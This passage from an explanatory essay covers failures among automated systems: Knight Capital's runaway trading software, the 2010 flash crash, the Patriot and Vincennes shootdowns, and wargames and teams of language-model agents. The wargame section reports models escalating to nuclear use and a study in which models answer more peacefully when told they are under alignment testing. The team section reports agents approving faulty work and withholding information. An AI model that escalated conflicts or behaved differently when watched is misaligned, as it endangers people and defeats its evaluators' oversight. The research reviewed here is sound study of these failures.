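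A software fault usually affects every copy of a program, so the harm per unit of time has to include all the copies running at once. The formula also assumes that harm builds up steadily, so it is of little use for a single irreversible act, such as shutting off a lander's engines in mid-air.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the New York Stock Exchange opened a new programme for small investors' orders. Knight Capital, a broker that handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed stocks, had updated its software to take part. Within about 45 minutes, the software built up unwanted positions worth billions of dollars, on which Knight lost over $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, described what happened in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight settled the case without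 admitting or denying the findings.

The fault was in SMARS, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to an earlier point in the program and did not retest Power Peg. After that change, Power Peg would no longer stop when an order was complete, but this did no harm while the function was inactive.

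For the new programme, Knight reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight meant to delete the old Power Peg code at the same time, but a technician failed to copy the new software to one of the eight SMARS servers, and nobody checked the work. The flag started the new function on seven servers but started Power Peg on the eighth, which kept sending orders for shares that Knight had already bought or sold. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but that information did not reach SMARS.

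SMARS turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 trades a second. The loss averaged about $10 million a minute, though part of it depended on the prices at which Knight later closed the positions.

Knight could have detected the fault before it cost anything. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The market opened at 9:30, so Knight had 89 minutes of warning, about twice as long as the failure lasted.

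After the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in one of Knight's accounts. The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not linked it to anything that could stop orders. The monitoring screen did not show the limit or raise an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The account also mixed positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where each had come from.

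Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its engineers searched for the problem while SMARS kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working. This increased the harm per minute, because the flag now activated Power Peg on those servers too. If orders were spread evenly across the servers, the share that went wrong rose from one in eight to all.

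A person could not have approved 1,500 trades a second, but one automatic limit might have been enough to stop them. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold without owning. If these positions grew at an even rate, they grew by a combined $2.5 million or so a second, so a $2 million limit would have stopped SMARS in under a second and let people decide whether to restart it. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some of one trading group's strategies.

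The server without the new software was a component failure, and the SEC noted that a simple double-check could have caught it. The failure was so expensive because of the reused flag, the old code and the missing count, none of which did any harm alone. Knight had a warning ten months earlier, when a trading desk accidentally used test data to generate prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system but did not ask whether other systems could send mistaken orders. Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under its rule on brokers' access to markets.

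### Why late corrections overshoot

Knight's engineers made the failure worse because they misdiagnosed it. A correction in the right direction can also make things worse if it comes too late. Someone in a cold shower turns up the heat, but the hot water takes several seconds to arrive. If they keep turning in the meantime, the water gets too hot, and then they turn it down too far.

Let *x* be the error, for example how far the water is from the right temperature. Suppose the correction is proportional to the error, with strength *k*, but responds to the error as it was *d* seconds ago. Then

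d*x*/d*t* = −*k* · *x*(*t* − *d*).

Without a delay, the error would shrink smoothly to zero. With a delay, it dies out only if

*k* · *d* < π/2 ≈ 1.57.

At the limit, the error swings forever without growing or shrinking. Substituting *x* = e^(iω*t*) into the equation gives ω = *k* and ω · *d* = π/2, so the correction is a quarter of a cycle late. With a longer delay, the correction pushes the wrong way for so much of each swing that the swings grow.

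The table shows this for *k* = 2 per second, if the error has been steady at 1 until the correction starts.

| Delay | *k* · *d* | Error at start | First overshoot | Next peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 1 | 1 | −0.50 | +0.24 |
| 1 second | 2 | 1 | −1.50 | +2.08 |

A person who can't react faster can compensate by correcting more gently. With a one-second delay, the error dies out at any correction strength below 1.57 per second, but gentler correction makes it last longer.

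This remedy has a limit if the error also grows by itself. If the error would double every second when left alone, adding that growth to the equation shows that no correction of this kind can control it once the delay exceeds about 1.44 seconds. Any correction strong enough to keep up with the growth would overshoot. If the error doubled every tenth of a second, the limit would be about 0.144 seconds, which is shorter than most people's reaction time.

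The model leaves out people's ability to anticipate, as when someone who knows the shower turns the tap once and waits. It also doesn't include limits on how strong a real correction can be, or the possibility that several people or programs are correcting the same error without knowing about one another. It assumes that a correction always pushes in the right direction, but Knight's made the problem worse. The model doesn't apply to switching a machine off, which can come too late but can't overshoot, because it involves no repeated adjustment.

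### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Knight's losses came mainly from one company's software. In the flash crash two years earlier, many companies' programs interacted, and prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) published a joint report on the crash that September.

According to the SEC's *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, the major US share indices were already down more than 4% from the previous close when they fell another 5% to 6% in minutes. The regulators traced the start of this drop to the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the regulators' reconstruction at length.

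At 2:32 PM in New York, a mutual fund group began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it owned. It used a program that aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or speed. High volume usually signals plenty of buyers, so a rule like this lets a large seller avoid flooding the market.

High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, were among the first buyers, but such firms hold very little for long. The 16 accounts that Kirilenko and colleagues classified as high-frequency traders made almost a third of all E-mini trades that day, yet their combined holdings stayed near zero. They quickly resold the contracts they bought, often to one another, which raised trading volume without adding buyers who wanted to keep the contracts.

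The selling program's rule was meant to slow selling in a thin market, but it could turn that extra volume into more selling. As an illustration, suppose traders pass each contract on so quickly that it changes hands *m* times within a minute. For every 100 contracts traded in one minute, the program sells 9 in the next, and these 9 produce 9*m* trades. If *m* is 5, the loop raises total volume to about 1.8 times what it would otherwise be. If *m* is more than about 11, the number of trades grows with each round, as the two booksellers' prices did.

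Other traders bought E-mini contracts while selling the corresponding shares, or funds that track them, to profit from the difference in price. This is normally useful because it keeps prices in the two markets consistent. That afternoon it also passed the selling pressure from futures to shares.

By 2:45:28 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Buyers' outstanding orders in the E-mini had fallen below 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level that morning. CME Group runs the exchange where the E-mini trades. Testifying to the Senate for the company, Duffy (2010) said that in the last moments several participants sold a total of 1,100 contracts in about half a second, and the price fell 12.75 points, or just over 1%.

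The exchange's computers then paused trading for five seconds. This feature, called Stop Logic, guards against chains of stop orders, which are instructions to sell automatically once the price falls to a certain level. Each sale can lower the price enough to trigger the next. For the E-mini, Stop Logic paused trading if such a chain would move the price by more than 6 points. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders but not trade. The market then reopened with an auction.

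Trading resumed at 2:45:33, and the price stabilised and then rose. But the stock market had not paused, and selling continued in many individual shares and funds, some of it from small investors' stop orders. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. By 3:08 most prices had recovered.

CME Group (2010) urged regulators to require similar pauses in other markets. The timing fits its view that the pause helped, but a single crash can't show what would have happened without the pause or whether trading halts work in general.

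### Did high-frequency traders cause the crash?

The effect of the 75,000-contract selling order depended on how many contracts somebody was willing to keep. Kirilenko and colleagues found that all the firms acting as go-betweens, fast and slow, never held more than 6,000 contracts between them, less than a twelfth of the order. The order was only 1.3% of that day's E-mini volume, which was 5.7 million contracts according to a letter from CME Group, but most of that volume came from contracts changing hands repeatedly.

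Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every account that traded the E-mini on the day of the crash and the three days before. They compared each group's buying and selling with price changes, second by second. Slower intermediaries, which they call market makers, normally bought as prices fell, but their behaviour changed during the crash. High-frequency traders traded in the same pattern as on the earlier days.

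This counts against the popular explanation that fast traders caused the crash by suddenly behaving differently, but it doesn't show that they were harmless. In the same data, high-frequency traders tended to buy during seconds when prices were rising and sell during seconds when they were falling. They often took the last contracts available at a price just before it moved. A summary of the research for LSE concludes that they are not simply an electronic version of traditional market makers. Other traders may barely notice this behaviour on an ordinary day, but it could speed up a fall when there are few buyers. If that happened here, the crash was an interaction failure in which one of the most important groups of programs was behaving as usual.

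Critics have also disputed the role of the mutual fund. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the fund never submitted orders that would trade immediately. If so, its program waited for buyers to accept its price and did not directly push the market down. But Menkveld and Yueshen, who studied the fund's own trades, found that half its sell orders were market orders, which accept whatever price is available. They also suggested that the usual link between the E-mini and a large fund that tracks the same index may have broken down during the crash. Other researchers found unusual trading patterns hours before the mutual fund began to sell.

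The regulators' explanation still seems the best supported, at least for the start of the crash. The fund's selling was unusually large, its program ignored price, and buyers' orders almost ran out while the program was running. How much of the fall came from high-frequency traders remains uncertain. Kirilenko and colleagues show that the traders' pattern did not change, but measuring their effect would require knowing how far the price would have fallen without them.

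### Price jumps shorter than a second

The flash crash lasted minutes, long enough for people to see it happening. Neil Johnson and colleagues looked for events too short for people to notice. In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), they reported 18,520 extreme jumps in US share prices between 2006 and 2011, each lasting less than 1.5 seconds. They argued that markets change abruptly at this speed, from a mixture of people and machines to machines alone. They found that crashes shorter than about 650 milliseconds and upward spikes shorter than about 950 milliseconds were especially frequent, and took this as evidence of the change.

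The speed of a price jump shows that people could not have intervened, but it does not show that machines reacting to one another caused the jump. One large order can cause an equally fast jump if few shares are for sale. Suppose 100 shares are for sale at $10.00, 100 at $10.05 and 100 at $10.20. An order to buy 300 shares raises the price by 2% at once, whether a person or a program sent it.

Golub, Keane and Poon proposed an explanation of this kind, blaming the way US trading is split among many exchanges and, in particular, intermarket sweep orders. Exchanges must normally check whether another exchange has a better price before they fill an order. A sweep order makes the sender responsible for that check, so the exchange can fill the order immediately at one price after another.

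Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, offer newer evidence for explanations based on a shortage of orders. They studied 100 heavily traded US stocks in each of two years and counted every price move of more than 0.8% that ran in one direction over more than ten trades in less than 1.5 seconds. They found 526 in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. Much of the increase came from 28 January 2021, when a rush by traders to buy back shares they had borrowed and sold produced 492 of these moves, 444 of them in American Airlines. Excluding that day, the 2021 total was still 969.

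In both years, the gap between buyers' and sellers' best prices had usually widened before a jump began. The largest single price moves tended to occur when there was little trading, which suggests they happened because few orders were waiting. Most jumps occurred just after the main session opened at 9:30 AM or just after it closed at 4:00 PM, when traders cancel many orders. Earlier work by the same group attributed 60% of such jumps in 2007 and 2008 to individual large orders.

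Henrichs and colleagues conclude that it often doesn't matter whether people or programs are responsible, because either can cancel orders and leave few in the market. They also point out that when there is little trading, programs have less opportunity to amplify a price change by reacting to it. The patterns stayed similar over the years as computers took over most trading, which is hard to reconcile with an abrupt change to a machine-only market. But Henrichs and colleagues did not have the full list of waiting orders, so they had to infer the cancellations, and they don't rule out other causes.

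Even if a shortage of waiting orders explains most of these price jumps, people still can't stop them, but the cause does affect the remedy. Regulators might try to slow trading programs down if the programs were amplifying one another's trades. Limits on how far one order can move the price would be more useful if the shortage is to blame.

### Forced selling in cryptocurrency

A market can also fall because its own protective rules force people to sell. Cryptocurrency exchanges let traders put down a small deposit and borrow the rest of the purchase price. If a drop in price nearly uses up the deposit, the exchange automatically sells the position to protect the lender. With a 10% deposit, a fall of just under 10% triggers the sale. Each forced sale can push the price down further and trigger more sales.

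On 10 October 2025, cryptocurrency prices fell sharply after US President Donald Trump threatened new tariffs on China, and exchanges closed positions funded with borrowed money on a very large scale. If every 1% fall triggers enough forced selling to lower the price by another 0.5%, an initial fall of 4% leads to further falls of 2%, 1%, 0.5% and so on, for a total of 8%. If every 1% fall triggers another fall of 1% or more, prices keep falling until new buyers arrive or no borrowed-money positions are left.

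Stop Logic was designed to interrupt this kind of chain in futures, but cryptocurrencies trade around the clock on many exchanges that have no common pause. It is hard to say how much of the October fall came from forced selling, since the tariff news would have lowered prices anyway. Slower liquidation would not necessarily have been safer, because while an exchange waits for a person to approve each sale, losses may use up the trader's deposit and reach the lender too.

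### When speed prevents harm

Some dangers develop too quickly for anyone to stop by hand. A car's airbag has to inflate within a few hundredths of a second, which is too fast for a person to approve it. Stop Logic halted the E-mini after a price fall that took half a second. An exchange official would probably have needed longer than that just to decide whether the price was real. An automatic safeguard can limit the potential damage by cutting the time to detect, decide and act from minutes to milliseconds.

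A safeguard needs a safe action to take. A futures market can stop for five seconds without much harm, and Knight could have stopped SMARS, though this would have delayed some customer orders. Ariane 5's guidance units stopped within milliseconds of detecting an error, but a rocket in flight needs guidance. A fast response is therefore most valuable where stopping is safe and the signal that triggers the response is reliable.

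It also helps if one organisation can stop everyone at once, as the exchange did when it halted all E-mini trading on 6 May 2010. Opposing armies have no such organisation, which is why Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018) warned that a "flash war" would be far worse than a flash crash.

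## How do interaction failures arise in weapon systems?

Nobody has reported a flash war. But armed forces have used highly automated air defences for decades, and some of these have shot down aircraft that were no threat to them. In the accidents below, crews had between one and about four minutes to identify the aircraft.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On 23 March 2003, early in the Iraq War, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down a British Tornado and killed both crew members. About ten days later it shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an Army Research Laboratory psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of the system, traces both losses to the way the Army used Patriot's automatic mode.

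Patriot fires only if an operator approves in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the air is more crowded and it is much easier to mistake one object for another. The Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to control each step of an interception. The Army came out of the war confident in the automation, then cut its crews' training and staffed them with less experienced people.

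Patriot classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, so the rules allowed the crew to fire in self-defence. The crew had about a minute to decide. *Machine Failing*, by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, says that testers already knew Patriot could confuse aircraft with such missiles, but nobody had corrected the fault or taught operators about it. Patriot's equipment for identifying friendly aircraft also worked badly. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found in 2005 that this problem had shown up in training exercises, and was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it.

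Two days after the Tornado's loss, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot destroyed the battery with a missile. Nobody died. Ding counts this as a third friendly-fire incident among 12 engagements, while Hawley counts two among 11.

Commanders now wanted a second look before Patriot fired, so units kept their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody made a launcher ready. Then Patriot reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director, an officer at battalion headquarters, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only meant to prepare to fire, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. As the interceptor neared the place where the ballistic missile should have been, its seeker found the F/A-18.

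Without the standby rule, Patriot would presumably have fired at the false track at once. The rule gave people a chance to stop it, but it also made the ordinary order "ready" amount to "fire" for any battery in automatic mode. Hawley thinks the director either didn't know which mode the batteries were in or forgot, which would make this a mode error.

Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. According to Ding, when Patriot radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could combine into a "ghost track", the path of an imaginary missile. If that happened here, each radar may have been working normally.

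The Army had taught its crews to trust the system without question, which encouraged automation bias, and its training relied on rote drills. Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is fully automatic in practice, regardless of the rules on human control. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews had done what they were trained to do and the board was judging them with hindsight.

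### The airliner that seemed to descend

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American warship in the Strait of Hormuz, shot down Iran Air flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's crew had mistaken the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. The ship's combat system, Aegis, correctly recorded the airliner's altitude as it climbed, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them, as an attacking aircraft might.

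The Aegis display gave altitude as a number but did not show whether it was rising or falling. In the middle of a battle, an operator had to work this out by comparing readings taken at different times, in his head or on a scratch pad. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the manufacturer, RCA, had served on ships with earlier versions of such systems during the Vietnam War. In the 1970s he argued for a display that showed the rate of change, but lost the argument.

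A later reconstruction by Kristen Ann Dotterway, a Navy captain, adds another possible cause. The Vincennes had labelled the airliner track 4474, while a nearby American ship, the USS Sides, had labelled it 4131. Aegis automatically merged the two tracks under 4131, then reused 4474 for a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. Anyone on the Vincennes who asked about 4474 would have received the altitude of an aircraft that really was descending, and Aegis did not alert the crew that the number had been reassigned.

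Ding treats this reconstruction as possible but not proven. Another explanation is that somebody mistook the shrinking distance to the airliner for a falling altitude. The official investigations emphasised stress and "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack interpret the evidence to match that expectation. Later studies gave more weight to information overload and awkward displays.

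The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If an operator confused distance with altitude, the indicator Jaffe wanted might have exposed the mistake. But if the crew asked about the wrong aircraft, the indicator would have shown a descent and made the error more convincing. The crew would have needed a warning that the number had been reused.

### Did the accidents begin in software development?

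Ding argues that the causes of both accidents date back years, to contracts that excluded users from the development process. Developers of US military software usually followed a "waterfall" process, in which they finalize the requirements first, then design, build and test the system in sequence. Operators try the system near the end, when changing its basic design costs too much. Jaffe recalled that the Navy reviewed RCA's written requirements for Aegis in a single meeting of a few hours.

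Some of Ding's evidence predates the Vincennes shootdown, so it is less subject to hindsight than an accident investigation. Congress's audit office published a report on unrealistic Aegis testing three weeks after the shootdown, but it had finished the interviews for the report that March. Test crews could often guess where and when a mock attack would come.

Ding contrasts his theory with two older ones. Perrow's normal-accident theory attributes accidents to complexity and tight coupling. According to high reliability theory, some organisations can run hazardous technology safely for long periods if they learn from failures and let experienced operators depart from procedure when necessary.

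The ghost tracks fit Perrow's theory fairly well, since developers would have had trouble foreseeing them. The Tornado's loss fits it less well because testers had found the danger beforehand. The Patriot crews' inexperience was a weakness, as high reliability theory implies, but even experts would have had only a minute to decide, using unreliable identification equipment.

Ding's third accident counts more directly against the high reliability view, because an experienced captain departed from normal procedure and made his ship less safe. In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned into the path of an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The crew were confused about which station controlled the ship. The captain had got used to running the steering system in backup mode, partly because he could not understand some of its automated functions, and this removed built-in safeguards.

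For contrast, Ding describes software that US Air Force developers had built in short cycles with its users. The Air Force used it to plan flights during the evacuation of Kabul in 2021, and when the number of flights overloaded it, the developers fixed the problem within 12 hours. Ding acknowledges that this was one short mission, and that a software failure would have had different consequences than in his other cases.

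These cases make it plausible that excluding users raises the risk, but they cannot show by how much. The waterfall process was standard, so it presumably also produced many systems that never had a serious accident. A stronger test would compare accident rates between the two ways of developing software. The theories also overlap because, as Ding says, a bad development process can produce a complex, tightly coupled system. Hawley also blames the waterfall process, yet he calls the Patriot shootdowns "normal accidents" in Perrow's sense. He had warned of such failures in a 1992 paper. He thinks specialists can predict what kinds of error will occur but not when.

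### The flash-war argument

The Patriot radars all belonged to one army, which could have tested them side by side, but opposing armies cannot test their weapons together because each keeps its software secret. People fear a flash war, in which two opposing systems would react to each other before anyone on either side could intervene.

Two weapon systems can escalate a conflict even when neither system's rule would do so alone, as happened with the two booksellers' prices. Suppose each side programs its patrol drones to answer any hostile act with one that is a step more forceful, on a ten-step scale from aiming a radar to bombing a base. In an exercise against a passive target, either system would respond once and stop. Against each other, at half a second per response, they would go from the lowest step to the highest in four and a half seconds.

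Competition makes slowing down difficult. If one side's weapons respond in a second and the other side's wait a minute for human approval, the slower side may lose its weapons before it can approve their use. Both sides might be better off if they each kept a person in the loop. But neither can easily check what the other has done, so each has a reason to automate regardless of what the other does.

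This argument draws on a loose comparison with the flash crash of 2010. Trading programs interact with one another all day, while many weapons sit idle until someone decides to use them, and ships and aircraft take time to move.

Armed forces also care about control, and the Patriot units twice gave up speed for more of it. After the Tornado's loss, they put their launchers on standby. After the F/A-18's loss, the Air Force, which had operational control of the units, required its specific approval for every shot. Hawley says getting approval often took too long to stop a ballistic missile, which effectively removed Patriot from the war. But Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles, so the restriction did little harm. Commanders might not have kept it if Iraq had still been firing.

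*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said humans will stay in control of the use of their nuclear weapons. These promises cover the final decision and still allow automation in the warnings and advice that lead up to it.

Keeping people in charge doesn't prevent escalation. The crew of the Vincennes decided to fire on a climbing airliner that Aegis was tracking correctly. But an exchange of fire that lasted seconds would not have to become a war, since leaders could still stop afterwards. Scholars disagree about whether wars ever start by accident. Ding points to this debate and cites Dan Reiter's 1995 article, which claims in its title that pre-emptive wars "almost never happen".

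### Wargames with language models

Machines could also push a crisis towards war through the advice they give. US national security agencies have begun to use large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and researchers have tested how such models behave in wargames. These experiments examine the choices political leaders make rather than the split-second control of weapons, so they are relevant to only part of the flash-war argument.

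In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Schneider and colleagues (2024) had copies of one language model lead eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. The countries chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack, and a language model updated the state of the world after each day. All five models tested, which are now obsolete, escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

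*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) repeated part of this experiment with one small model, whose average escalation score was 6.37. Telling the model to write down ways to de-escalate before acting lowered the score to 2.76 and stopped the nuclear attacks. Making its output less random lowered the score to 3.33. The paper concludes that calls to restrict such models are premature. But the countries still escalated somewhat, and a user could also change the instructions to make the model a more aggressive adviser.

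Experiments with newer models have produced very different results. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play 21 nuclear crisis games against one another or against copies of themselves. Each turn, both players announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. King's College London, where Payne works, reports that tactical nuclear weapons appeared in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

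Payne also built in accidents, which occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more extreme one, and the opponent was not told. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times, twice by accident. In both accidents, the model had already chosen a step close to the top of the scale.

Jensen and colleagues asked eight models single questions instead of having them play a game. Each model answered every question five times, for about 380,000 answers in all. In the crisis scenarios, each model chose to use nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers but threatened to use them in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

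Repetition alone could explain part of the gap between 2% and 95%. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and with two players that makes about 31 choices per game. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear attack, the share of games with at least one would be

1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 47%.

The rest must come from something else, such as the scenarios, the choice of models or the way the players reacted to each other.

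*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) suggests that escalation may come from the goals that a game gives its players. League and Dawson, who work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, had AI models play out a border crisis between two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue. When the models wrote their own moves and set their own aims, they avoided war, even when Red received extra tactical nuclear weapons. Once Red was ordered to settle the dispute on its own terms, the game turned nuclear. One of Payne's results is consistent with this. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline, but in all of its games with one.

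In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) instead blame the models' training texts, which they consider heavily skewed towards coercion and deterrence. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they cannot tell which explanation is right. They propose a few hundred runs with one model, varying only the goals and how players choose their moves.

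We would learn little about a real crisis from even a large experiment of this kind without something to compare it with. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues compared models with 107 national security experts in a US–China wargame, and Payne reports that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts. But those models are old too, and Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with their models' answers. Their models were also inconsistent. When asked the same crisis question five times, a model gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases, and in 24% it chose a nuclear option in some runs but not in others.

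Models may also behave differently when they know they are being tested. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models, including several of the newest, to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. Adding one sentence saying that the model was being tested for alignment with human values reduced the average from 20.7 to 7.3 and lowered every model's score. A model that a government tests openly before buying may therefore seem more peaceful during the test than it is in later use.

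## How do AI agents fail when they work together?

In the wargames, language models played against one another, but companies more often want them to work as a team. A team can fail in ways a single agent can't, because an agent may do its own part properly and still mislead the next one.

### Passing on work in plain text

In a common arrangement, a coordinator agent reads the user's request, splits up the job and writes an instruction for each worker agent in ordinary language. A worker may read dozens of documents, but it reports back in a few paragraphs, and the other agents usually see only those. Agents have to compress what they know into messages, and some of it gets lost. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) call this a "coordination tax" in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*.

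Suppose someone asks a coordinator agent for a meeting room in Leeds that holds 40 people, costs less than £500 and has step-free access. The coordinator passes on the city, the number of people and the price, but leaves out step-free access. A second agent finds a room that fits the instruction. A third checks the room against the same instruction and approves it. The mistake is discovered only when a guest in a wheelchair arrives. Mars Polar Lander's altitude rule was lost in much the same way, as it was in the requirements for the whole lander but not in the programmers' specification.

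Fixed fields can hold wrong values, but they make missing information easier to notice than free text does. A conventional booking program might have a field for access requirements and stop if it was empty, whereas a sentence that leaves them out still reads like a complete instruction. Free text can also hide how much an agent checked before making a claim. An agent could write "The supplier is reliable" after going through ten years of accounts or after reading only the supplier's website.

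*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes failures among agents that had to estimate probabilities. In a team that worked in sequence, later agents gave a confident figure without checking whether the earlier evidence had any substance. In a team that criticised one another's answers, a minority with the right answer gave way to the majority. These are single cases, so they don't show how common these failures are.

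### How small errors add up

Take a job of 100 steps in which each step goes right 99% of the time and a single wrong step spoils the result. If errors are independent, the chance that every step goes right is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%.

Now add a checker that corrects 80% of the errors and never spoils a correct step. Only 0.2% of steps stay wrong, and the chance of success rises to

0.998¹⁰⁰ ≈ 82%.

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives a general limit. If *n* agents each do a separate part of a job, and each fails with probability *p*, the chance that at least one part fails is at most *n* · *p*, which is *n* times a single agent's chance of failing at its part. By the same reasoning, a checker that catches a share *d* of the errors lowers the limit on this ratio from *n* to *n* · (1 − *d*). For the 100 steps, the limit falls from 100 to 20, while the actual ratio falls from 63 to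 18.

Real errors are rarely independent, which can make the 37% too low. Suppose that nine jobs in ten are easy and always succeed, while in the tenth each step fails 10% of the time. The average step is still 99% reliable, but 90% of jobs succeed because the errors are concentrated in a few of them.

A model's errors can also make later ones more likely, as they did in experiments cited by Li and colleagues. This doesn't change the 37%, since the calculation already assumes that one error ruins the job, but it makes recovery harder in jobs where errors can be fixed.

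### Checkers with the same blind spots

Dependence between agents does more damage when one checks the other's work. A developer can build both the worker and the checker on one model and give them different instructions. If the model has learned something false about a piece of software, the worker will rely on that error and the checker may well approve it. This is a common-mode failure, like that of Ariane 5's two guidance units.

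The table uses the same 100-step job, with two assumptions. Checkers never catch a certain share of the errors, because they have the same blind spots as the worker, and each checker independently catches 80% of the rest.

| Share of errors that no checker catches | Success with one checker | Success with two |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 96% |
| 25% | 67% | 76% |
| 50% | 55% | 59% |
| All | 37% | 37% |

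If the share is 25%, even an unlimited number of checkers could not raise the success rate above about 78%. These shares are illustrative, and a developer would have to measure the actual share for each combination of models and tasks.

Combining different models in a team could reduce shared blind spots, but it doesn't always improve results. Kim and colleagues tested 13 mixed teams on a web research task. Those with a coordinator scored 12.6 percentage points lower, on average, than teams that used only the stronger model. Those whose members debated as equals scored 2 points higher, mostly because of the stronger model. The researchers counted successes, not shared errors, so mixing may still have removed some blind spots, but a weaker model can also add more errors of its own.

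Giving the checker evidence from outside the conversation probably helps more. A checker that runs the code or looks up the cited source no longer relies only on the model's judgment.

### The MAST catalogue of failures

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied seven popular frameworks for building agent teams and identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups. They called this catalogue MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy). According to the abstract of the conference version, they developed the categories by analysing 150 traces, which are records of what the agents wrote and did. Six expert annotators took part, and their agreement was 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. A language model then helped label a larger collection of more than 1,600 traces.

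The three groups are flaws in the system's design or instructions, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of the result. In an earlier version of the study, with a little over 200 traces, these groups made up about 42%, 37% and 21% of failures. In the larger collection, the share for misalignment between agents fell to 32.3%. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) still quotes the older figures from the earlier version.

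Some of the most frequent failures have little to do with teamwork. Agents disobeyed the task's specification in 11.8% of the labelled failures, approved a faulty result in 9.1%, and drifted away from the task in 7.4%. They ignored another agent's input in only 1.9% and withheld information in 0.8%. The true share of withheld information may be higher, because annotators can spot an omission only if they know what the agent should have passed on.

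These figures are shares of failures, so they don't measure how often a team will fail. Labelling the cause of a failure also takes judgement. In the meeting room example, an annotator could blame the coordinator for a poor instruction, the second agent for not asking, or the third for a shallow check. And a language model that labels traces may miss the same errors as the models that produced them.

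The traces come from models released between 2023 and early 2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to the models of late 2026. Some evidence suggests that the categories still apply. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) used them on runs by three somewhat newer models and compared failed runs with successful ones. For Gemini-3-Flash, wrong verification appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. The figures were 83% and 43% for Kimi-K2, and 94% and 50% for GPT-OSS-120B. Part of this gap exists almost by definition, since a run that ends with a wrong answer has often passed a bad check. The differences between models are more informative and suggest that some verify their work much better than others.

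The catalogue fits less well when agents belong to different people or companies and keep their information private. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) finds that three of MAST's 14 failures, including the loss of conversation history, don't arise in that setting, because they require a shared process. Other failures arise instead, such as an agent never discovering that another has the ability it needs.

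### One agent or several?

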